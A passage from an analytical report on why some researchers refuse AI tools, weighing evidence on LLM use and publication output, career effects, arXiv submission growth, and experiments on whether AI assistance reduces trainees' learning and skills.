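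That does not help someone without such experts nearby. The objection is a good reason not to demand refusal from everyone, and especially not to blame trainees who give in. But it does not show that a secure professor is wrong to refuse, and if anything, it removes the professor's best excuse for using AI.

### Whether refusing makes research worse

An LLM that reads a manuscript before submission may find an error that the authors and two busy reviewers would miss, such as a wrong sign in an equation or a total that doesn't match its table. An author who refuses that check on principle may publish a mistake that others build on.

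AI can also let researchers do work that would otherwise wait. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Times Higher Education that he had pasted a low-resolution image of an equation into Claude and received working code within seconds. Claude also cut work on his simulations from days or weeks to hours. According to FQxI's *Large Language Models Are Not the Problem*, the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris uses LLMs to test an idea before she takes it to a colleague, and her team reviews AI-assisted code as strictly as any other. A reply to Hogg, *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), attributes many of the alarming predictions to a confusion between "writing science" and "doing science", which implies that a machine could write papers without taking over the science.

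Refusers can answer that AI may improve a paper while doing harm elsewhere. Moriarty himself conceded that he would once have given the coding to a student, who would have gained physical intuition from struggling with it. The chemist Lynn Kamerlin, who regularly uses AI to search for information, warned that it now invents references so plausible that some get past experts. Refusers have a weaker case against using AI to check a paper for errors, because the authors have already done their thinking and can verify each reported mistake. Those who object only to handing over thought have little reason to refuse such a check, and the AI Accountability Lab's rules leave room for uses that a researcher can justify. An objection to the AI companies is still a reason to refuse, but researchers have to weigh it against the errors they might otherwise miss.

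Jowsey and colleagues go further and deny that AI could improve their kind of research. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher reads interviews many times, develops themes from them and treats her own background as part of the interpretation. If a model interprets the interviews, she is no longer using that method. In *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026), Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues reply that total rejection could stop the method from developing and isolate the field. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the concerns about meaning and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting every use of AI. She prefers to distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis.

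Her distinction exposes a gap in the refusers' argument. They called AI inappropriate "in all phases" of the analysis, according to Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Their argument from method is a strong objection to letting a model choose the themes, but a weaker one to asking it to find every interview that mentions money after the researcher has read them all. To rule out that second use, the refusers need their argument from social and environmental justice.

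### Whether one person's refusal changes anything

No AI company will notice the loss of one subscription, and other candidates for the same post will keep using the tools. Abstaining is also less common than it was in 2023. The share of authors Chen and colleagues counted as resistant fell from 52.9% in 2023–2024 to 37.2% in 2026, though much of this fall probably reflects the general spread of AI-like prose, because an author with only one paper in a year counts as resistant whenever that paper's abstract does not look AI-assisted.

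One answer is that people can refuse to take part in something wrong even if it continues without them. The academic who retypes code takes this view, while admitting to other unethical habits, such as consuming chocolate and coffee. This answer doesn't depend on refusal working, but it will persuade only people who already think using AI is wrong.

Refusers can also argue that a small effect matters if it reaches the right people. A laboratory head who writes her papers without AI shows six or seven trainees that this is still possible. If users create pressure by making AI look normal, non-users can relieve some of that pressure, though probably less when there are few of them left.

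A third answer is to refuse together. The mathematicians founded an association for this reason, and some laboratories have opted out as a group. Shared habits within a field may also help researchers keep refusing. More than half of the initially resistant authors in mathematics, and in physics and astronomy, remained resistant through 2026, compared with about a quarter or less in computer science, engineering and business. Differences in how these fields write abstracts may account for some of that gap.

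Hogg doubted that a whole field could enforce a ban on LLMs. Enforcement would violate researchers' academic freedom and rely on detectors that would keep failing as models improved. He had more hope for conventions, such as treating an LLM like a colleague who is not a co-author. A researcher might ask such a colleague to help find a paper or speed up some code, but not to write the introduction.

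### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between refusers and reluctant users depends on facts, although experiments can't settle whether Moran should care that a company used his books. The first factual question is whether using AI improves a trainee's chances of getting a job or grant. If it helps little, trainees can refuse without losing much, and the argument from competition fails. If it helps a great deal, refusers are asking trainees to make a real sacrifice.

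They also disagree about whether using AI weakens people's skills, and which uses do. If students who use AI learn as much as those who don't, Trotta's fears for research students are unfounded and he loses one of his best arguments, although the objections to energy use and corporate power are unaffected.

Finally, refusers and reluctant users disagree about whether researchers can limit their AI use collectively. A reluctant user who believes that everyone else will keep using AI has a reason to continue too, even if she agrees with the refusers about everything else. She might stop if her laboratory or field adopted a limit she could trust others to keep.

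## Whether AI use advances careers, and what it does to science

Trainees who use AI reluctantly tend to believe that they would publish fewer papers without it, and that publishing fewer papers would keep them from getting a job. Several teams have tested the first belief on very large numbers of papers, but there is much less evidence on the second.

### Output before and after adopting an LLM

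In the best-known study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

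To detect LLM use, the team had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the wording of the rewrites with that of the originals. Software then estimated the share of each later abstract that an LLM had probably written, much as Liu and colleagues did for biomedical papers. The team counted authors as adopters from the month when that share first passed a set threshold in one of their abstracts.

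The team excluded papers in the core AI subfields, where output was growing rapidly anyway, and followed 168,553 authors month by month from January 2022. It compared the change in adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters. For example, if adopters' output rose by 50% and non-adopters' by 10%, the method would attribute a 36% increase to adoption (1.5 divided by 1.1). Because the method compares authors with their own past, high output before adoption doesn't by itself raise the estimate.

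| Increase in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All adopters** | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| **Asian names, institutions in Asia** | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| **Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries** | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions are a crude guide to a researcher's first language, since someone with a Chinese name may have grown up speaking English. Still, the pattern fits the equity case, because the researchers who probably find English hardest gained the most. Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that LLMs had caused the increases.

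### A gain that random flags can produce

Three French economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), found a flaw in how the study dated adoption. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, they pointed out that a detector is more likely to flag an author in a month when the author posts many papers. If the detector flags each paper independently with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting at least one flag. The month of "adoption" therefore tends to be a busy one, while the month before it, which serves as the baseline, tends to be quiet because it can't contain any flagged papers.

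Suppose a detector flags one paper in five at random, and papers arrive at random, averaging one a month per author. Authors then average 0.8 unflagged papers and 0.2 flagged ones a month. The month before an author's first flag can contain only unflagged papers, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months average 1, so output seems to rise by 25% after adoption, although nobody's habits have changed.

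Renault and colleagues found the same effect in real data from arXiv. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave an average increase of about 43%. Replacing the LLM detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and random flags gave about 35%. Running the LLM detector on papers that predated ChatGPT still gave about 12%. The critique has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*, according to Université Paris-Saclay.

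Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepting that the flaw was real but arguing that it explained only part of the increase. Their detector flagged about 15% of papers at the usual threshold. At that rate, the formula in the critique gives a false increase of about 17%, roughly half of the 36% originally reported for arXiv. The detector's estimate was still about 13% higher than the estimate from flagging papers at random at the same rate.

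They also tried a comparison that the flaw could not affect. They used papers from 2023 to identify adopters, then compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on the threshold, while the same procedure found no increase in data from before ChatGPT. However, this comparison had no control group, so the increase includes the effects of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024. A more cautious test, which included later LLM adopters in its control group, found an increase of about 7%.

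A gain of 7–25% is therefore easier to defend than the original figure for arXiv. The same flaw probably inflates the larger gains for authors in Asia, and by more than it inflates the gains for native English speakers. The false increase grows with the share of papers that a detector flags, and authors in non-English-speaking countries use LLMs more.

Even the smaller gain may not be entirely due to AI, because busy authors may use LLMs when they already have a lot to write. A postdoc with three projects to finish has more reason to seek help with writing, and would have posted more papers that year anyway. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which analysed 1.1 million papers, found more LLM-modified text in papers whose first authors posted preprints frequently.

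### Whether the extra papers pass peer review

Researchers can post preprints without peer review, so extra preprints might never reach a journal. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) counts peer-reviewed articles instead. The version updated in October 2026 covers economics, psychology and the other social sciences from 2019 to 2025.

They started with words that earlier researchers had linked to AI writing, and kept the 12 that had become at least three times as common in their data between 2021 and 2025. They classified authors as AI-assisted writers if their papers' titles and abstracts used these words more after ChatGPT's release. The team matched 53,709 such authors with an equal number of others who had similar publication records, career lengths and fields before the release. The AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their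 matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

These researchers had averaged 0.64 papers in 2022, so the 72% increase amounts to about half a paper a year. Articles in the top 5% of journals increased by 81%, slightly more than articles elsewhere, while the average standing of the journals rose by about 1%. The standing of each author's best journal of the year rose by 5%, and part of that rise remained after the team adjusted for how many papers the author had published.

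Matching deals with differences that existed before ChatGPT, but authors who publish more papers afterwards are still more likely to be put in the AI group by chance. Suppose that a fifth of all papers contain one of the 12 words by chance, and that no author had used them before. Someone who publishes one paper after 2022 has a 20% chance of being counted as an AI-assisted writer, while someone who publishes five has a 67% chance. The AI group would then be more productive even if none of its members had used an LLM. This resembles the flaw that Renault and colleagues found, and it probably makes the 72% too high, although it is hard to say by how much.

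The study also included only authors who had published both before and after ChatGPT's release, so it leaves out people who stopped publishing in 2022 and newcomers who published their first paper later, including many of today's doctoral students.

### Three times the papers, and who gets counted as an AI user

The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

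These figures cover all AI methods, most of them much older than ChatGPT. The team trained a language model to identify AI research from titles and abstracts, and its labels matched well with those experts gave a sample of papers by hand. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. A biologist who trained a neural network to count cells in 2016 would be classed as an AI user, but one who had ChatGPT write her discussion section in 2024 would not, unless her title or abstract suggested that she had used AI in the research.

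A scientist counted as an AI user after publishing a single AI paper, which creates a large selection effect. In a hypothetical field, 900 scientists publish two papers each over careers of equal length, and 100 publish 20 each. One paper in a hundred, chosen at random, uses AI, and AI has no effect on anyone's output. About 2% of the first group and 18% of the second will have at least one AI paper, or about 18 people from each group. These 36 AI users average 11 papers, while the other 964 average about 3.5. The AI users look three times as productive only because people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI.

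Hao and colleagues tested for this by matching 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. Most of the original gap in papers disappeared in this comparison.

The team concluded that AI itself contributed to the remaining difference. It may well have, but the comparison is still biased in favour of AI users. The other group includes only people who never published an AI paper, and anyone whose output grew later in their career had more chances to publish one and so be excluded from that group. AI users may also have chosen more fashionable topics or joined richer laboratories.

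The same study found that junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for non-users. About 45% of the AI users became leaders, a rate around 14% higher than among non-users, but in four of the six disciplines this difference passed only a very lenient statistical test (p < 0.2). The study counted someone as a leader if they had been the last author on a paper, a position that usually goes to the head of the project in these fields. Last authorship is a sign of seniority but not evidence of a permanent job.

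The team excluded everyone who was still publishing after 2022 so that it could analyse complete careers. All 2.3 million scientists in this part of the study had therefore stopped publishing by about the time ChatGPT appeared. Their careers may show that learning machine learning was a good move for a young scientist in 2015, when few had done so, but they can't show how using a chatbot affects a postdoc's career in 2026.

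### Whether more papers lead to jobs or grants

None of these teams tracked how researchers fared in job applications, grant competitions or promotion reviews. The closest evidence comes from Gross, Shvadron and Zhang's 2026 study of American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering, summarised by Contaldi (2026). The share of dissertations with AI-generated text in their abstracts rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% between January and May 2026. Graduates who had such text in their dissertations were less likely to stay in academia.

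This is the opposite of what researchers who fear falling behind would expect, but it does not show that AI harmed anyone's prospects. Students who have already accepted a job at a company have little reason to perfect a thesis that few people will read, so they may rely more on AI to write it. AI use may also be more common in fields where many graduates leave for industry. The finding does show that heavy use of AI for writing does not guarantee an academic career.

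Committees count publications, so extra papers probably help, though likely only modestly, at least with the LLMs available up to mid-2024. For a postdoc who would otherwise have had four papers, a 7–25% increase means at most one more. That could make the difference between two close candidates, but many applicants differ by more than one paper.

In the example, Ana and Ben compete for a post worth 100, and each loses skill worth 10 by using AI. Using it is worthwhile for one of them, when the other doesn't, only if it raises their chance of getting the post from 50% to more than 60%. Nobody has measured whether an extra paper raises the chance that much. A trainee who stopped using AI for writing in 2024 was therefore probably taking a smaller risk than the headlines of "three times more papers" suggest. The risk may have grown since then, because the tools can now do much more than write.

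### The surge in submissions

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for an effect of AI on the number of papers arXiv receives each month. He fitted a trend to past submissions, allowing for seasons and the number of weekdays in each month, and looked for times when growth had changed. This method doesn't require detecting AI writing or deciding when any author adopted AI.

Outside computer science, arXiv submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's overall historical rate. This also suggests that early LLMs had a modest effect on output. If a fifth of authors had adopted them and become 36% more productive, total submissions would have risen by about 7%, almost an extra year of growth. A productivity gain of only 7% among the same authors would have raised the total by just over 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

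Growth then sped up abruptly. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their trend. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, more than in any earlier month. Mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

The surge followed the release in late 2025 of models that could work on their own for long periods, and it was strongest in fields where research can be done at a desk. Theoretical and experimental particle physicists are a useful comparison because they share conferences and funding. Growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. The timing and the pattern across fields make AI the most plausible cause, though submission counts can't show which papers it helped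 to write. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent analysed the data and wrote the first draft in under four hours. He estimated that the usual methods would have taken at least a working week.

The number of different authors posting mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which explains about two-thirds of the growth in papers, so a few prolific people can't account for most of it. Average output among those who posted that month rose from 1.11 papers to 1.27. For a trainee who doesn't use AI, the main change is that many more people now have a new paper to show.

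The people who run arXiv have complained of thin, fragmented and machine-written submissions, and in October they limited how many each account can make. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked LLM output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. Many preprints go on to journals and conferences, where some reviewers also use AI. About 21% of reviews at one large machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI, according to an estimate reported in *Nature* that Contaldi cites.

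### Why the advantage shrinks while the penalty remains

As with Ana and Ben, the value of extra papers depends on whether the other applicants also write more. Suppose that 100 people apply for a post and the committee interviews the ten with the most papers. Mei ranks 15th with eight papers. If only she uses AI and writes 50% more, she has 12 papers, passes the fifth-ranked applicant, who has 11, and gets an interview. If all 100 applicants write 50% more, Mei still has 12 papers but ranks 15th and does not get an interview.

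If everyone except the applicant in fifth place uses AI, she keeps her 11 papers, but everyone else who had at least eight now has at least 12. She falls to 15th place or lower and loses her interview. Widespread use removes the advantage Mei would have had as an early adopter and makes abstaining more harmful to an applicant's chances. As more people use AI, the belief that it will put a trainee ahead therefore becomes less accurate, while the belief that abstainers fall behind may become more accurate.

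This assumes that the committee keeps counting papers in the same way. Contaldi warned that, in the affected fields, publication counts after late 2025 are not comparable with earlier ones. A mathematician who published six papers before 2025 may have achieved more than one who has published ten since, so a committee that knows this has a reason to read some of the papers.

### Polished prose as a sign of quality

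Reviewers and editors have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful research. In their *Science* study, Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether good writing is still a useful sign. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The team found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores so that it didn't have to wait for publication. It also found the reversal when it measured promotional language.

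Elaborate scientific prose once took time and command of a subject to write, but an LLM can now produce it for any paper. The result does not show that using an LLM makes research worse, because the most elaborate LLM-assisted papers may be those in which the model wrote most of the text, perhaps for authors who took less care throughout. The publication test also covered a short period, so it partly measures how quickly a paper got through review. The conference scores don't depend on review speed, which makes the result more convincing.

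Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on the reputation of authors and their universities if good prose no longer helps them choose which papers to take seriously. That would hurt some of the people AI editing was supposed to help. A Nepali ecologist could use AI to submit a paper in flawless English, but an editor might still take it less seriously because her university is little known.

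### A narrower range of topics and smaller teams

Hao and colleagues also studied how AI methods affect science as a whole. They mapped papers by subject, using the same kind of software that Abdulhai and colleagues used on essays. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

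A collection of AI papers is nearly 5% less varied than an equally large collection of other papers. This does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, since AI papers were less than 1% of the total. Some of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, because two abstracts that describe training a neural network will look somewhat alike even if one is about tumours and the other about earthquakes. But a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed more concentration among AI papers.

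The team attributes this to AI working best where there is plenty of data. Topics whose papers mention data more often also had a larger share of AI papers, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the early decades of machine learning to 0.43 in the LLM period. A scientist who wants to use AI has good reason to choose a question with a large public dataset over one that needs years of fieldwork. If many scientists do this, questions with little data get less attention even if they are more important.

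Papers that used AI also led to less exchange among the researchers who built on them. Ten later papers that cite the same study form 45 pairs in which one could cite the other. The team counted how many of these possible citations existed and found 22% fewer when the original study used AI. Many researchers seemed to work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results, which increases the risk of duplicated work.

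LLMs may, however, broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters cited 11.9% more books and somewhat newer papers, and did not favour famous work. A chatbot can find a useful passage in a book that its user would never have opened. The two results are compatible, because researchers could well read more widely and still concentrate on the same topics.

AI projects also had smaller teams, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists. Teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 scientists who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other papers, a difference of 31%. They had only 11% fewer established scientists. These figures don't show that software replaced students, because AI projects may involve less laboratory work, which requires many people.

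Contaldi found a similar shift after the release of the latest models. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics compared with the same months of 2025. In quantitative biology it rose by 44%, although the total number of papers fell. The records don't include career stage, so they can't show how many of these authors may be students publishing alone for the first time and how many may be professors using AI to finish work they would once have given to a student.

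## Whether trainees who use AI learn less

When a professor gives a student's work to an AI agent, the student loses the practice, but she may lose it just as easily if she keeps the work and has AI do it.

People worry that trainees who use AI will fail to learn skills or will forget the ones they have. If an agent fits every statistical model for a doctoral student from her first week, she may never learn how to do it. If she learned as an undergraduate but lets an agent take over for three years, she may forget. Agents may also become so reliable that neither matters, just as few scientists mind that they can't work out a square root by hand. Most experiments test whether people learn something new. There is much less evidence on forgetting, and no experiment can show which skills researchers will need in ten years.

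### Learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Each had to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

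The programmers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, but the paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to do it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* explains results like this with "desirable difficulties", the psychologists Bjork and Bjork's term for obstacles that slow people down but help them learn.

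More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the problem isn't confined to beginners. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to look for this result. But the quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure whether the gap would last. The participants also had no use for Trio afterwards, whereas a researcher who needed it for a thesis would have gone back to it.

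A better-known experiment provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while sensors recorded their brain activity. In a fourth session, which only 18 people attended, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools were given ChatGPT. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, and some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided.

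Trotta cited this study as evidence of long-term harm. But weaker brain activity while ChatGPT writes most of an essay may show only that people did less work. The claim of a lasting effect depends on those of the 18 who gave up ChatGPT for the fourth session, who had not practised writing unaided in the first three sessions. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argued for a more conservative interpretation, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings from other scientists. The study is better evidence that people remember little of a text they did not write.

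### Tests taken later, without AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high-school mathematics classes, students who practised with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided part of the harm.

In one experiment, university students who were allowed to use AI learned more than those who were not. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. Some students in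 the AI group broke the rules during the test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain.

A week later, the students took a second test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and again without AI. Nobody broke the rules. The AI group still scored about 4 points higher on the test, and graders rated their essays slightly higher. Either difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.08), but together they make it unlikely that access to AI did these students much harm.

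Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which learners used AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI users scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than those who had not used it, which would put a typical AI user ahead of roughly 57% of the comparison group. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors rather than an ordinary chatbot, so the effect may be less favourable with the tools researchers actually use.

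The programmers and the undergraduates may have had different results because they used the time AI saved differently. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to hurry. The undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct answers, and most used the full 35 minutes with or without AI. Those with access to AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching.

Students outside a laboratory can stop when the assignment is done. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did equally well in exams. The losses were concentrated among the AI users who finished fastest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern on a large online tutoring platform. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students finished word problems faster but later did worse on them in supervised tests. Many other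 things changed for students over the same years, but supervised students did not speed up, so AI is the most likely cause.

A trainee who uses AI to finish sooner is more like the students who hurried than like the undergraduates at Middlebury. She might learn more if she spent the saved hours understanding the result, but she would then lose much of the speed that made the tool attractive.

### Explanations and answers

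Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had the chatbot and sorted nearly all of them into six groups. On average, programmers without it took about 25 minutes and scored 67% on the quiz.

| How programmers used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then had it write the code** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
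| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI and finished slightly sooner. Those who kept asking the chatbot to fix their errors learned the least and took the longest. Programmers who had the chatbot write everything still seemed able to learn if they questioned it afterwards, though only two people did this.

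These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who asks how a library works may be more curious or more able than someone who pastes in the answer, and might have scored higher anyway. The undergraduates' results have the same weakness. Students who had AI do the work for them submitted excellent essays in the first session, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who never had AI. Only about six people, 9% of the AI users, worked this way.

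Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included hiding the answers, making learners take notes and giving them a fixed sequence of prompts. In the other two, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT, and written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Written guidance did raise scores in another of the six experiments, so advising a student to use AI only to understand things may or may not be enough.

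Lehmann and colleagues ran two experiments with people learning to program. On average, access to an LLM made no difference to what they learned, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. Those who asked for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood the material better. This would explain why the averages differ so much between studies, because each sample contains a different mix of the two groups.

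In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt AI-generated problems before a lesson, then followed them for seven weeks. The pretest could improve their initial understanding, but whether they retained it depended on how they practised afterwards.

### Whether a practised skill fades

In *AI Dry July* (2026), a data scientist describes struggling during a coaching session to remember some functions for rearranging tables, although they had done such work hundreds of times. It felt like returning to a foreign language after years without speaking it. They also felt a constant urge to open Claude while writing the aims of a grant proposal with colleagues. They decided to give up most uses of AI for a month.

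One person forgetting a few functions one day proves little, and people forgot functions before AI. Someone who once knew them well could also relearn them quickly, but a trainee may never have learned them.

Liu, Christian and colleagues studied a related problem in adults who already knew some arithmetic. In their largest experiment, participants solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, and a random half had access to a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the chatbot group solved 71%, compared with 77% for the group that had worked alone. The gap was wider in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% compared with 74%, but that version may have excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

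Participants who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well on a test beforehand.

The participants had probably lost some practice and, above all, the willingness to keep trying, since nobody forgets fractions in fifteen minutes. They earned nothing for a correct answer, so many may not have seen the point of doing arithmetic by hand after AI had done it for them. A doctoral student cares more about her thesis than they did about arithmetic, but the data scientist's urge to open Claude suggests that caring about the work may not remove the temptation.

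Liu and colleagues describe most earlier evidence that AI erodes skills as correlational or based on small samples. People generally lose skills they stop using, so it is plausible that researchers do too, but nobody knows how fast skills like statistics fade or how long they take to recover.

### How much time AI saves

Some trainees may accept learning less if AI saves them a lot of time, but programmers in a 2025 trial were poor judges of whether it saved them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, held at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

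The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had saved them 20%.

That result is now out of date because the tools have improved greatly. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were an estimated 4% faster, although both estimates are also consistent with a slight slowdown.

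METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, and these tasks would have shown a large gain.

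METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, including 129 academics or doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has not saved a week if she would never have built it without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains.

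AI probably saves most programmers time now, but nobody has reliably measured how much. The first trial tested experts on code they knew well. Trainees more often do something new, where AI could save them more time but also reduce their learning more.

### Whether the skills will still matter

Learning less would matter little if researchers no longer needed the skills they missed. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) makes a strong case that some skills are becoming unnecessary. An analysis in particle physics often takes up most of a doctorate. Physicists gave AI agents archived data from large particle colliders and found that the agents could do most of such an analysis, including writing and correcting the code and documenting the results. To experts who gave them a cursory review, the agents' reports usually looked like the work of a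 junior graduate student.

People had similar fears about earlier tools such as calculators, which did not end mathematical reasoning. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* replies that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, whereas generative AI can review the literature, form hypotheses and analyse data, which are skills that doctoral students are training to learn. This difference shows that more is at stake than with calculators, but not that people will always need to do these things themselves.

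A better reason for trainees to keep learning is that somebody has to notice when an AI agent is wrong. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) reports that agents usually found the instruments and took the measurements, but often failed to work out the correct physical quantity from them or applied the wrong scientific model. The agents did much better when given a complete set of data, so part of the problem was how they collected it. The study recommends using agents as assistants while people interpret the results.

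An analysis can contain errors that are hard to see even when its code is flawless. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes how this can happen when a researcher gives an agent a dataset and a broad question. The agent looks at the data, picks a hypothesis that looks promising and tests it on the same data. This makes the test invalid, though it would have been valid if somebody had chosen the hypothesis in advance.

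Suppose a drug has no effect, and an AI agent tests it in 20 separate groups of patients. Each test has a 5% chance of producing a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that reports only the most striking result will therefore often report an effect that doesn't exist, even if its code is correct. A trainee needs to understand statistics to know to ask how many tests the agent ran.

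People make this mistake too, but with an agent, researchers can replay how it chose a hypothesis. Other agents may also learn to catch such errors, as proof checkers already do in mathematics. Human checking could therefore become less necessary, probably sooner for routine code than for judging whether a researcher has interpreted a measurement correctly. The particle physicists still expected complex analyses with new techniques to need a lot of hands-on human work.

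Trainees can't know which skills will stay useful. The safest ones to learn are probably those that help them judge a result, such as statistics and debugging, rather than the exact names of functions. But Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging, and it is hard to learn to judge an analysis without ever doing one.

### Choosing speed under a deadline

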